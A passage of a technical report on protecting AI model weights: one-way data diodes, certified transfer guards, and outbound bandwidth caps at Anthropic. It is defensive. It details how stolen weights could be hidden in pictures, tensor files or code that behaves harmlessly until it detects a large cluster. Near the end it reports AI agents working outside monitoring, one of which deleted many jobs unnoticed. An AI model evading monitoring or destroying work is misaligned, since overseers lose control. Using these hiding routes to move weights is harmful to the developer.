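Most packet losses come from a receiver that can't keep up. Story and den Besten sent a billion random bits (125 megabytes) through their diode up to 10,000 times in each configuration and compared the result with the original. They traced 99.99 percent of the missing packets to a full buffer at the receiving end. The rest, about one packet in 50 million, were lost either in the operating system or because of a hardware fault. Both kinds of loss came in clusters, the largest of more than 100 packets.

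A success rate that is high enough for small files can be too low for large ones. In one configuration, 99.99 percent of the transfers succeeded. The reference model is as large as 16,000 of those transfers combined, so all of it would arrive intact only about 20 percent of the time. Some configurations had no failures in 10,000 attempts, but that isn't enough to show that they can complete 16,000 in a row.

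At 100 gigabits per second, the receiver has to absorb 12.5 gigabytes every second without pausing. The default buffer on Story and den Besten's Linux machines, 213 kilobytes, would fill in 17 microseconds. An older experiment at 10 gigabits per second, *Achieveing reliable UDP transmission at 10 Gb/s using BSD socket* (2017), eliminated packet loss for all but the smaller packets, mainly by enlarging a similar buffer to 12 megabytes. At 100 gigabits per second, the larger buffer would fill in about one millisecond, and even a 2-gigabyte buffer would fill in 0.16 seconds.

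The number of packets is also a problem. At 100 gigabits per second, a new 8-kilobyte packet arrives every 0.66 microseconds. *Beyond UDP* (2026), a paper on digital radio receivers, reports that handling one through the operating system's normal interface takes one to two microseconds. It also counts up to five trips across the memory bus for every byte, which at that rate would create up to 62.5 gigabytes of memory traffic per second before any program had used the data.

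Fast receivers avoid most of this work by letting the network card write packets directly into a program's memory. *A-GHOST* (2026), a system for analysing detector data on a GPU, used this method at speeds from 40 to almost 100 gigabits per second without dropping packets. The sender and receiver were in the same machine, joined by an external connection. The test shows that a receiver can accept data at this speed, but it didn't involve a diode or write files to storage.

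Storage also has to write data as fast as the link delivers it. The drive in Dong and colleagues' test wrote about 4.5 gigabytes per second, so a 100-gigabit link would need at least three such drives working in parallel. If the drives stopped, a server with 512 gigabytes of memory could hold incoming data for at most 41 seconds, about a quarter of the time needed to receive 2 terabytes.

### Getting complete files across

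Commercial diodes have an intermediary server, called a proxy, at each end of the one-way link. Arbit (2021) calls its two boxes the Pitcher and the Catcher. An engineer's computer makes a normal TCP connection to the sending proxy, which removes the TCP layer, numbers the data and sends it through the diode as UDP packets. The receiving proxy puts the packets back in order and opens a new TCP connection to the destination.

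These are two separate connections, so the acknowledgements can mislead the engineer. The sending proxy confirms that it has received the file, and the engineer's software reports success, even if half the packets are lost in the diode. *Design for a TCP/IP transparent FPGA-based network diode* (Kerkhof, 2021) also attributes permanent data loss to small buffers and software errors in the proxies. The thesis proposes moving the proxies' work into an FPGA with a target speed of 10 gigabits per second. Its simulations examine how large the buffer must be when the two connections run at different speeds. Kerkhof recommends keeping the buffer small by turning off TCP's automatic slowing on the trusted side, where the owner controls the network.

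Pacing means limiting the sender to a speed the receiver can sustain, which the owner first has to find. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) demonstrates a suitable method on a server that couldn't handle a full 100 gigabits per second. The experimenters raised the rate until the server lost packets, then measured its losses during very short bursts. The second test matters because a burst can overflow a buffer even when the average rate is low.

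Slowing the transfer doesn't always help, however. When Story and den Besten's receiving program used a single thread to read packets and write them out, only 33 percent of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.6 percent at full speed. With a separate thread for writing, every transfer at the slower speed succeeded. They recommend fixing the receiver before adding error correction, because the extra calculations can slow it down and cause more losses.

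Forward error correction means sending extra data from which the receiver can repair a damaged transfer. An erasure code is a form of it that replaces missing packets. In the simplest case, the sender transmits packets A and B and a third packet, A ⊕ B, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If A is lost, the receiver can calculate it:

A = B ⊕ (A ⊕ B)

Practical codes do the same with larger groups. If a block has k data packets and r repair packets, the receiver can usually rebuild the data from any k of them, even if the other r are lost.

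Lidi, a program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds repair data using an efficient erasure code called RaptorQ. In Story and den Besten's tests, 99.3 percent of lidi transfers succeeded with the default 2 percent of repair data, and all of them succeeded with 50 percent. So much repair data was probably necessary because packets were lost in clusters. In a variant described in Lidi's *Performance and fiability parameters*, a default block contains about 41 data packets and 4 repair packets, so a cluster of 100 missing packets would wipe out two whole blocks.

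Spreading neighbouring packets over several blocks reduces the damage. UDPcast, another program in Story and den Besten's tests, divides data into eight groups, each with its own repair packets. Some transfers failed at every speed with 8 repair packets for every 128 data packets, but none failed at 500 or 750 megabits per second with 32.

Repeated sending is easier to implement. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, transmits 100 packets, then repeats them before moving on, so it can survive losing up to 100 packets in a row. None of its transfers failed with this setting, even at full speed. BAE Systems sends the data over two diodes at the same time, which also protects against the failure of a diode or server. Using two diodes requires twice the equipment, while repetition on one link halves its useful speed.

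| Method | Data sent for a 2 TB file | Time at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 TB | 160 seconds |
| 10% repair data | 2.2 TB | 176 seconds |
| 50% repair data | 3 TB | 240 seconds |
| Everything sent twice | 4 TB | 320 seconds |

Even doubling the transfer time may be acceptable for datasets that can take hours to send. Processing power limits the use of repair codes more than transfer time does. The documentation for the lidi variant gives a maximum of 3 gigabits per second for each sending thread, so reaching 100 gigabits per second would take about 34 threads if throughput scaled perfectly.

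None of these methods guarantees that a file is complete, so the receiver has to check it. The sender can include a manifest, which lists the pieces with a hash for each. A hash is a short value calculated from the data, and even a one-bit change almost always produces a different one. Pydiode sends a single hash for the whole transfer, which reveals an error but not its location. If the sender divides 2 terabytes into 1-gigabyte pieces, a list of 2,000 hashes takes only 64 kilobytes, and the receiver can identify which pieces are damaged.

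Someone still has to tell the sender which pieces were damaged. On a cluster with only an inward diode, a person on the high side could read the list and ask a colleague outside to send them again. Dave's *Air-Gapped Network* proposes an automatic acknowledgement for each file, in place of the packet-by-packet replies that a diode blocks. Any such reply is outward traffic, but it can be very small. At one bit per gigabyte, the report for a 2-terabyte transfer is 2,000 bits. Even if an attacker controlled every bit, leaking the reference model would take 8 billion such reports.

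### The route to 400 and 800 gigabits

No company appears to sell a single diode that runs at 400 gigabits per second. The most direct way to reach that speed is to run links in parallel. Thales' *TSF 401* (2026), a filter for traffic between networks, can already use a second incoming diode to reach a total of 20 gigabits per second. Garland's box has four 100-gigabit paths, for a combined 400 gigabits per second. To send one large file over all four, the sender would have to split it and the receiver would have to reassemble it. Two such boxes, or eight pairs of Patton's modules, would provide 800 gigabits per second. No published test shows that either arrangement can transfer files at those speeds.

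A faster single link should also be possible. Most 400-gigabit equipment uses several lanes at once, as Patton's four-wavelength module does at 100 gigabits, and leaving out the return transmitter doesn't become harder as the lanes get faster. *A 400Gbit Ethernet core enabling High Data Rate Streaming from FPGAs* (Liu, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a 400-gigabit link developed for radio telescopes. Forward error correction built into the Ethernet connection repairs wrong bits before the network card checks the packet, so fewer packets are discarded. It can't restore a packet that the receiver drops because its buffer is full, so a diode would still need an erasure code or repetition.

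Experiments with one-way traffic suggest that a single server can receive several hundred gigabits per second. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a server moved about 360 gigabits per second from its network card through main memory to two GPUs, losing packets only during startup. On a diode, the sender could transmit dummy data first so that these losses would do no harm.

*A Scalable Two-Stage Back-End Architecture for 400GbE Data Acquisition Systems* (Perro, Durante and Colombo, 2026) describes a test of a similar arrangement at CERN. The team combined three 100-gigabit streams on one 400-gigabit link and received 297 gigabits per second in total. All 5 terabytes arrived without a missing or misplaced packet. The team put the error rate below 2 × 10⁻¹³, or at most about three wrong bits in 2 terabytes. Both teams used short copper cables and ordinary two-way equipment, and their receivers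 didn't write the data to drives.

The rest of the server becomes a limit at 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. A standard 16-lane PCIe 5.0 expansion slot carries 63 gigabytes per second in each direction, so one receiving card would need two of them or a PCIe 6.0 slot, which is twice as fast. The memory in Liu and colleagues' server could move about 130 gigabytes per second, but writing the incoming data to memory and reading it out again would take 200. At the speed of the drive in Dong and colleagues' test, storing the data would take about 12 drives at 400 gigabits per second and about 23 at 800.

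Protocol filtering also needs more circuitry at higher speeds. An FPGA processes a fixed amount of data in each tick of its clock. Dong and colleagues ran part of their design at 312.5 million ticks per second. At that rate, a filter has to process 40 bytes per tick on a 100-gigabit link, 160 bytes at 400 gigabits and 320 bytes at 800 gigabits. The smallest Ethernet packet is 64 bytes, so at 100 gigabits the filter examines parts of at most two packets at once. At 800 gigabits, almost four packets can arrive in a single tick, and the chip needs extra circuits to check them in parallel.

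Existing products suggest that this is difficult. MLE's *Multi Gigabit Smart Data Diodes and Red/Black Network Separation* (2026) describes an FPGA card that handles TCP and UDP without software, but its one-way speed is 10 gigabits per second. Owl Cyber Defense advertises 100 gigabits per second but doesn't explain in its brochure how much of each packet its card examines. An AI developer could simplify the task by accepting only large packets in one simple format. An 8-kilobyte packet takes about 26 ticks to pass through the 800-gigabit filter, which leaves time to check its header before the next packet arrives.

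### What a diode lets through

A diode controls the direction of data but doesn't inspect its content. The certification report on Arbit's product states that incoming information passes to the output "without further processing". A dataset with hidden malicious code crosses as light pulses like any other dataset. A protocol filter can reject packets in the wrong format, but an attacker can put the same code in a correctly formatted file. Hashes don't help if an attacker changes a file before it reaches the sending proxy, because the hash will match the changed version. A digital signature from the system that created the file would reveal the change, unless the attacker also controls that system.

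Dave therefore adds a separate service that cleans incoming files before people on the isolated network can use them. That service and the receiving proxy can also be attacked, because they have to process whatever comes through the diode. A specially made packet could exploit a bug in the software that reassembles files. An attacker who took over the receiving proxy this way could alter every dataset and software package entering the cluster.

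This is a reason to keep the receiving software small, even if it is less efficient. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode, which uses only Python's standard library. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own but depends on 887,355 lines of outside code. Lidi was the fastest reliable program in their Linux tests, taking 1.61 seconds per transfer compared with 2.35 for pydiode. For a cluster that holds model weights, having far less code to inspect may be worth the extra time.

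## Government-certified transfer guards

A diode carries malicious code and stolen weights as readily as any other data, so something else has to inspect what crosses. Guards do this on classified government networks. The best-known scheme for approving them is American, and it has led to guards that can check short, rigidly formatted messages very thoroughly. An AI developer mostly needs to move source code, software packages and large arrays of numbers, and no guard can check those in the same way.

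### The American approval scheme

The US National Security Agency (NSA) approves guards through its National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, which calls its security requirements Raise the Bar. According to the NSA web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, these requirements are meant for every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information or that a company sells for export.

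The requirements are available only on government networks. The latest version mentioned in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Department of Defense presentation (Adam, 2024), is 4.1, from July 2022. According to Adam, the office updates the requirements every year, so agencies may be following a newer version.

The office also keeps a list of approved products, called the baseline. Adam (2023), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a longer version of the same presentation, describes how a product gets onto the list and into use. A certified laboratory first tests every feature, including those the first customer doesn't plan to use. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* describes this assessment as taking months and including attempts to break in. A second round of tests follows at the installation site. The owner must then apply patches and renew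 the approval every year, and significant changes to the product go back to the laboratory.

Adam advises agencies to buy an approved product if they can, because building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Installing an existing guard is much quicker. Boeing's product page, *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection*, gives an average installation time of 180 days for its guard, which has hundreds of installations.

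In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) cancelled the two directives that gave the office its powers. The NSA's director still tests products and advises agencies, but now sets cross-domain requirements through an interagency committee. The memorandum gave that committee 90 days to review its policies and another 90 to cancel or revise them, so some of the rules could still be changing in December 2026.

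These requirements apply to national security systems. A private AI developer's cluster doesn't count as one unless the company runs it for an agency, so the company may install any guard it likes. It can probably buy a certified one too, since Owl Cyber Defense's *XD Bridge ST* advertises an approved guard to operators of critical infrastructure. Getting a guard approved for new kinds of files would be harder. A private company lacks the in-agency support office where the process starts, and the office's portal requires a government smart card.

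AI developers would also be unusual customers. Bachicha (2022) notes in *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, that even the US national laboratories have different problems from the typical buyer of a cross-domain solution. A developer that asked a vendor to add a filter for its own file formats would be paying for a modified product. If the original product was already approved, the modified version would need new laboratory tests.

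### British and Australian guidance

Britain and Australia publish much more of their advice, which makes it easier for a private company to follow. Britain's NCSC issued new cross-domain guidance in May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, it is for organisations that expect a targeted attack and would suffer badly if it succeeded. The designer first lists the data flows the organisation needs, then builds a sequence of functions for each, so that confidence in the data grows as it crosses.

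For new designs, this approach largely replaces an older set of 13 principles, each of which describes protection against one type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. The NCSC still uses these principles to assess products but is phasing out its old standard designs for importing and exporting data.

The Australian rules are more prescriptive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires a break in the network protocol at every layer of a cross-domain solution. Owners must test the system after every change to its configuration and at least every six months. Every three months, they must also check a sample of logged transfers against their policy to find any that the system should have stopped. An organisation planning such a system for a SECRET or TOP SECRET network must consult the Directorate and follow its directions.

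A developer could adopt most of this without anyone's approval, but would lack an independent laboratory's assessment of the finished system, which is the main thing the American scheme adds.

### One file's route through a guard

Suppose a researcher on the high side wants to send out the result of an evaluation. The file contains the name of a test and a score between 0 and 9,999. OPSWAT's *Data Diodes in Transfer CDS* describes a common layout for the opposite direction, in which one diode leads into an inspection zone and another leads out of it. With the same layout facing outward, the file would go through these steps:

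1. A server at the edge of the high side receives the file, identifies the sender and checks that this person is allowed to release results.
2. The server ends the network connection and keeps only the contents of the file. This is the protocol break, and it removes anything hidden in the packet headers. The first diode then carries the contents into the inspection zone.
3. A program checks that the file really is the type it claims to be. A compressed archive renamed as a text file fails here.
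4. A parser reads each field and compares it with a schema, a precise description of what the file may contain. The test name has to be on a list of 256 names, and the score has to be a whole number in the right range.
5. The guard throws the original away and writes a new file from the two values it has read. Extra spaces, comments and unused fields disappear because the guard never copies them.
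6. A second program, written by different people, repeats the checks on the new file. An attacker who finds a bug in one program then still has to get past the other.
7. The guard applies the release policy. It can send the file on automatically, reject it or hold it for a person to approve.
8. The second diode carries the new file to the low side.
9. The guard records the sender, the time, a hash of the file and the decision in a log that the sender can't change. It also logs rejected files, which may be the first sign of an attack.

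A guard should reject anything it doesn't recognise. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2020), calls this a basic difference between cross-domain systems and ordinary security products. The rule is easy to apply to a file with two fields. For larger files, the filters depend on whether the file is entering or leaving. OPSWAT scans incoming files with more than 30 antivirus engines and removes active content such as macros. It searches outgoing files for sensitive information and limits which types may leave.

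### What a fixed format guarantees

The step that protects the weights is the rebuilding, because it limits how much information the file can hold. If a guard accepts N different files of some type, each file it releases can carry at most

bits = log₂ N

With 256 test names and 10,000 possible scores, N is 2.56 million and each result carries at most 21.3 bits. A laboratory that released 10,000 results a day would send out about 213,000 bits. At that rate, leaking the reference model would take about 200,000 years, even if an attacker chose every test name and score. The timing of each release could also carry some information, but the guard can reduce this by releasing results in batches at fixed times.

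The guard enforces this limit by checking that each score is one of 10,000 permitted values, without having to detect an attack or verify that the score is genuine. Governments already use guards for this kind of traffic, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists fixed-format messages between government and military systems among their typical uses.

Simple pictures are nearly as easy to check for malicious code. A guard can decode a picture into rows of pixels and write them out in the plainest available format. This makes pictures fairly safe to bring in, because any combination of pixels is a valid picture and none of them is an instruction that a computer would run.

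Sending pictures out is riskier. An 800 by 600 picture at 24 bits per pixel can hold 1.44 megabytes. An attacker who changed only the last bit of each colour value could hide 180 kilobytes without any visible difference. The guard could overwrite those bits, but the attacker could then use the next ones. If the picture is a chart of 1,000 measurements, sending the measurements and redrawing the chart outside is much better. At 16 bits each, the measurements take up 2 kilobytes.

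### Why code resists inspection

A guard can check that source code follows the rules of the programming language. Checking that the code is safe is much harder, because safety depends on what the code does when it runs. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. A guard could reject every program it can't fully analyse, but that would block most of the software an AI developer uses.

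Harmful code doesn't have to look unusual. A training program normally opens weight files, copies them between machines and writes to storage. A malicious version might do the same things but send the files to a different destination. Running the program in a test environment first would reveal some attacks, but the program could run harmlessly until a certain date, or until it detected that it was on a cluster with 2,000 GPUs.

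A guard can't remove malicious behaviour from code by rebuilding it, because the rebuilt program has to do what the original did. Rebuilding can still strip comments and put the layout into a standard form, which leaves fewer places to hide data in outgoing code.

Other kinds of software are harder still:

- Container images, such as the sandbox images used in reinforcement learning, can hold several gigabytes and thousands of programs, many of them without source code.
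- Compiled GPU kernels are small programs in the processor's own machine code. Compiling removes most of the names and structure that would help a reviewer understand them.
- Notebooks combine code, notes and results in one document. The results can include pictures and tables, so a guard has to inspect several formats nested inside another.

The developer can avoid some of this by sending simpler components and building from them on the high side. It can bring in source code and compile the kernels there, or individual packages and build the container images from a list. The source code and the compiler still have to be trustworthy, but people can at least read the source.

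Malicious code that gets in through a container image still has to send the weights out to steal them. If the only outward route is the 21-bit result format, the code can send out almost none of the weights, though it could still sabotage a training run.

### A valid tensor file may hold anything

Weights, gradients and activations are stored as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A tensor file is usually a short header followed by the numbers. A guard can check that the header is correct and that the file has the right length, but checking the numbers one by one reveals very little.

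A standard 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. Only one in 256 of the possible bit patterns does not represent an ordinary number. A guard that rejected those patterns would still leave an attacker about 31.99 usable bits per number. Accepting only values between −1 and 1 would remove about one more bit. An attacker could encrypt stolen data, write it into the remaining bits and produce a file that passed every format check.

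An attacker may not need to disguise model weights, because they are already valid tensors. The attacker could divide the reference model into 2,000 files of 1 gigabyte each and label them as activations. Rounding the numbers before release would reduce the leak but might not make it harmless. If the guard kept four bits per number, it would still pass a four-bit copy of the weights, which RAND considers usable.

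Statistical tests can check for patterns that genuine activations should have, but they are not format checks and can't set a limit as firm as 21.3 bits per file. The simplest policy is to let no tensors out and have researchers send summaries instead.

| File | What a guard can verify | What can still get through | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | Every field | About 21 bits | None needed |
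| Simple picture | Dimensions and colour values | Up to 1.44 MB of hidden data at 800 by 600 | The plotted numbers |
| Source code | Grammar and known malicious code | Harmful behaviour that looks normal | Code that people have reviewed and signed |
| Container image | List of files and known malware | New malware in compiled programs | A package list, with the image built inside |
| Compiled GPU kernel | File structure | Almost any behaviour | Source code, compiled inside |
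| Notebook | Structure of the document | Harmful code, or data hidden in the results | Code and results as separate files |
| Tensor | Shape, number type and length | Any data of the same size | Summary figures |

### A guard with a formally verified core

A guard has to open files that an attacker may have designed to exploit a bug in its parser, and such a file could take control of the guard. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, presents a design that limits the damage by running on seL4, a microkernel whose developers have proved mathematically that it works as specified. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can communicate with each other.

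In vCDS, the high side and the low side are two virtual machines, separate simulated computers on the same processor. Each runs Linux, which is far too large to prove correct. The microkernel gives every component a fixed set of permissions, which the designers choose before they build the system. The low side can write to an area of memory that the high side can read, and there is no channel in the other direction, so this works as a software diode. If results have to return, they go through a guard and a second one-way channel.

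The proof shows that the microkernel's code does what its specification describes, and further proofs show that a correctly configured system keeps its components apart. An attacker who took over Linux on the high side therefore couldn't exploit a microkernel bug to create a new route to the low side.

Several other parts of the design have no such proof. Daughety and colleagues point out that the proofs don't cover timing, so a program on one side might signal to the other by changing how long operations take. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as expected and that the specification and proof-checking software are correct. The researchers knew of no method for proving that a particular system's permissions had been set correctly, which is a serious gap because the software diode works only if those settings are right. The prototype also encrypts its memory with a feature of AMD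 processors so that it can run in someone else's data centre, but other researchers have found attacks on that feature.

The proof also does not cover the filters. The prototype checks traffic with Snort, an ordinary intrusion detection program, and uses a hash function that nobody has formally verified. Even a perfectly isolated filter can let the wrong file through. Daughety and colleagues write that the verified code base has no software vulnerabilities, but this can apply only to the microkernel.

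They also criticise existing cross-domain products for running on software without formal proofs. That criticism may be too broad, since Green Hills Software reports that one entry on the NSA's list runs on its INTEGRITY-178 operating system, which has a Common Criteria rating of EAL 6+.

For an AI cluster, a verified microkernel would probably be most useful inside the inspection zone, between the parsers and the program that makes the release decision. Two physical diodes could still separate the zone from the networks on either side, so a mistake in the permissions would not by itself open a return path.

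### Speed under inspection

A guard's quoted speed may be its line rate, which is how fast data moves through its network connections, or its inspected rate, which is how fast it can process files with all its filters running. The inspected rate is the one that matters for a training programme, but vendors don't always make clear which they are quoting.

Boeing reports testing the standard version of its HardwareWall guard at up to 6 gigabits per second and a smaller version for vehicles and aircraft at up to 800 megabits per second. It doesn't specify the file type or filters used in those tests. No maker of a certified guard appears to have published a transfer rate for container images or other complex files under full inspection.

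The vCDS prototype, which isn't a certified product, moved 327 megabytes per second (2.6 gigabits) from the low side to the high side when the high side only received the data. The rate fell to 151 megabytes per second (1.2 gigabits) when the high side also processed it. An ordinary Linux program doing the same work managed 214 megabytes per second, so most of the slowdown came from the processing rather than the microkernel.

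| Flow | Boeing standard, 6 Gbps | Boeing small, 800 Mbps | vCDS with processing, 1.2 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages (192 GB) | 4.3 minutes | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Text dataset (60 TB) | 22 hours | 6.9 days | 4.6 days |
| One week's sandbox images (130 TB) | 2 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| Multimodal dataset (1 PB) | 15 days | 116 days | 77 days |
| Multimodal dataset, larger pictures (4.7 PB) | 73 days | 1.5 years | 1 year |
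| Reference model, outward | 44 minutes | 5.6 hours | 3.7 hours |

Bringing in a petabyte of training data over a 40-day run, along with the sandbox images, would take about 4.1 gigabits per second. One Boeing guard could handle both if it maintained its top speed under full inspection. At the prototype's rate, the images alone would arrive more slowly than the developer used them. Any of the three guards could keep up with the 60-terabyte text dataset, which needs about 0.14 gigabits per second over the same 40 days.

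A developer can mostly overcome limits on inspection capacity by buying more servers. Files are largely independent of one another, so ten inspection servers can check roughly ten times as many as one. More servers don't make the content of code and tensors easier to assess, because the same assessment is needed for each file whichever server handles it.

Slow inspection can also lose files, because the receiving side can't signal back through a diode to slow the sender down. OPSWAT's product manual *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)* recommends limiting file sizes and splitting very large files before they enter. The guard then has to reassemble the pieces before inspecting them, because a parser can't check an incomplete container image.

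As the last row of the table shows, a guard needs a separate outbound speed limit. A fast guard with one badly written rule could let the whole reference model out in less than an hour.

### Cloud transfer services

The nearest precedent for moving software in bulk into an isolated cluster comes from cloud providers, which run separate regions, or groups of data centres, for classified government work and must keep the software there up to date. Oracle sends its cloud software updates from lower-security to higher-security networks through cross-domain solutions that it runs as an internal service.

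In its 2020 paper, AWS described AWS Diode, a service that takes files customers put in ordinary cloud storage and transfers them to another security domain. It accepts many file types, including compiled code from automated build systems. At the time, companies could use it only to supply the US government with data or services. AWS now labels the paper a historical reference, but the government has kept expanding its use of such transfers. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency received approval to move software from an unclassified development environment to a classified one with an AWS cross-domain solution. Staff had previously burned files onto CDs and carried them across.

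Microsoft has a similar service. *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret* (2023) announced approval to move software, documents and images into Microsoft's Secret region, using content filters and a hardware-enforced one-way link. Microsoft was the first cloud provider to get this approval while meeting the Raise the Bar requirements. The service has since expanded beyond file transfers. Pulumi's *listListFlowsByPipeline* (2026), a programming reference for the service, includes settings for messages, live streams and requests to remote programs. Each flow can have its own data type, schema and policies.

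So US authorities already accept compiled code that travels inward through automatic filters, even though no filter can prove the code harmless. In these documents, neither AWS nor Microsoft gives a transfer speed or explains how it inspects such code. The services probably handle large volumes, because a cloud region runs so much software, but outsiders can't tell whether they could take in 130 terabytes of container images a week.

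The precedent also covers only one of the two transfer directions an AI developer needs. Oracle's updates and Microsoft's approved transfers go to the more sensitive network, so they don't show that a guard can safely release large or complex files from it.

AWS says that each conventional cross-domain system needs extensive customisation, and that changing its rules without putting its approval at risk can be cumbersome. AI researchers change their file formats often, so they would do better to agree on a few simple formats for outgoing results and keep them stable than to ask for a new rule with every experiment.

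### How much people can review

A guard can hold any file it can't clear automatically until a person approves it. This works for a small number of short files. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each 5-kilobyte result can check about 100 a day. A full set of evaluation transcripts can reach 5.6 gigabytes, which would take one person about 45 working years to read at that pace.

A laboratory with 10,000 releases a day could instead have people check a random sample. Suppose they review a share f of the files and have a chance p of noticing that a reviewed file contains stolen data. If a thief uses n files, the chance of catching at least one is

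1 − (1 − fp)ⁿ

One reviewer can check 1 percent of 10,000 releases a day. Even if the reviewer notices only 1 percent of the bad files they check, a thief who hid data in every 5-kilobyte result would have a 63 percent chance of being caught on the first day, after taking at most 50 megabytes, and a 99.9 percent chance within a week. At that rate, copying the whole reference model would take 110 years.

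If each file were 5.6 gigabytes, the thief would need only 357 files to move the whole model, and the same reviewer would have a 3.5 percent chance of catching any of them. Limiting file size therefore improves security more than adding reviewers, because it forces the thief to take the same risk many more times.

If reviewers can't see the hidden data at all, p is zero and no amount of sampling helps. No reader would notice data hidden in the last bits of a picture or the digits of a tensor, so human review can't replace a strict format.

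A laboratory could release scores and other fixed-format results automatically and have people check a sample. It could require a person to approve written reports, short transcripts and pictures before release. If those made up 1 percent of 10,000 daily releases, one full-time reviewer could handle those 100 files, or two if the laboratory required a second opinion on each.

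## Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth

A guard limits what a single file can carry, but it can let the wrong file through. An outbound cap still helps when that happens because it limits the total data that can leave, whatever the files contain. Anthropic has used limits of this kind since May 2025 but hasn't published how tight they are. A training cluster needs to send out very little, so a cap could delay a thief for years. A public service sends out so much text that a cap may delay a thief by only days or weeks, and someone has to notice the theft in that time.

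### From a proposal to a working control

In February 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting uploads from the servers that run a language model to roughly what its customers need (cited in Brown, Rivera et al., 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*). An answer to a customer takes up only a few kilobytes, so moving the weights over a link just wide enough for the answers would be slow, even for an attacker who controls every server behind it.

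Anthropic's own limits came later. The web page for its safety policy still lists the security controls it was planning in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). They include decoy weight files and a requirement that several people approve access to weights, but no limit on outbound bandwidth.

Anthropic announced "preliminary" controls on egress (outbound) bandwidth in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is part of Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's security levels. Most of the new measures copied good practice at other companies, but Anthropic called the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

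Anthropic gave several reasons for the controls. Setting a limit had forced its engineers to find out which data was leaving their systems and why, which also helped them detect attacks. Unusual traffic could trigger an automatic block. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also saw the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it might one day need.

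### Anthropic's statements in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists egress controls first among ten notable protections for its weights. It describes them as network-level restrictions that make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic uses the same words in a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. These descriptions no longer call the controls "preliminary", but they include no number, so outsiders can't tell how much the limits have tightened. RAND recommends hardware enforcement from SL4 upward, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether hardware enforces its limits.

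A second risk report followed in August. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report again lists ten controls, including the bandwidth limits. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. The limits may therefore have weaknesses that the company knows about and chose not to publish.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminals, corporate spies and other attackers below the level of a determined state. The protections don't cover state hackers who target the company specifically, or employees with access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL5 is meant to stop those attackers.

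Stronger isolation is still at an early stage. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. It had put little effort into the physical security such a network would need. The project's plan, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, includes "green lines" for limited remote connections, so the network's owner would still have to decide how much data each connection may carry.

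### What a cap adds on a public service

Suppose a data centre sends its users 1 terabyte of text a day. The average rate is

8 trillion bits / 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 megabits per second

A cap at this rate would let all the answers through if demand were constant, but it could also carry the 2-terabyte reference model in two days.

The cap is harder to set because demand varies. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, the link has to allow about 185 megabits per second, and a thief who also filled the quiet hours could send the whole model in one day. The owner can prevent this by also limiting the total sent each day. The rate cap is still needed, because on a fast link with only a daily limit, a thief could use up the allowance in minutes, before anyone could respond.

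A thief who used the full capacity would stop answers from reaching customers, and staff would probably notice within minutes. To stay hidden, the thief can use only a small share. At 1 percent of the capacity, copying the whole model takes 200 days and copying a tenth of it takes 20 days. Without a cap, the thief could use the spare capacity of a much faster link and finish in hours without delaying any answers.

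The extra time is useful only if the defenders have some chance of noticing. If that chance is p on each day, a theft that lasts T days succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 5 percent chance of detection per day, a two-day theft succeeds 90 percent of the time, a 20-day theft 36 percent of the time, and a 200-day theft about once in 28,500 attempts. The formula overstates the defender's advantage, however, because a thief who sends less each day is also less likely to be noticed on any given day.

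Incidents described in the August commentary suggest that detection may be slower than response. Contractors at outside companies obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it. They got no weights, but in two weeks a thief using 1 percent of a link that carries 1 terabyte a day could take 140 gigabytes, or 7 percent of the reference model.

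In another case, AI agents were working outside Anthropic's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

Both incidents involved people or agents using models, and neither tested the bandwidth controls. Counting bytes on an outbound link is much simpler than judging an agent's behaviour, and a counter can cover all the traffic instead of a sample. But a counter won't detect stolen data that replaces part of a real answer, because the total stays the same. Finding such data requires the owner to check the content of the answers, for example by replay verification, in which a trusted machine recomputes them. Anthropic's October update describes a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. The company built it mainly to detect tampering with its models.

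### How much text providers send

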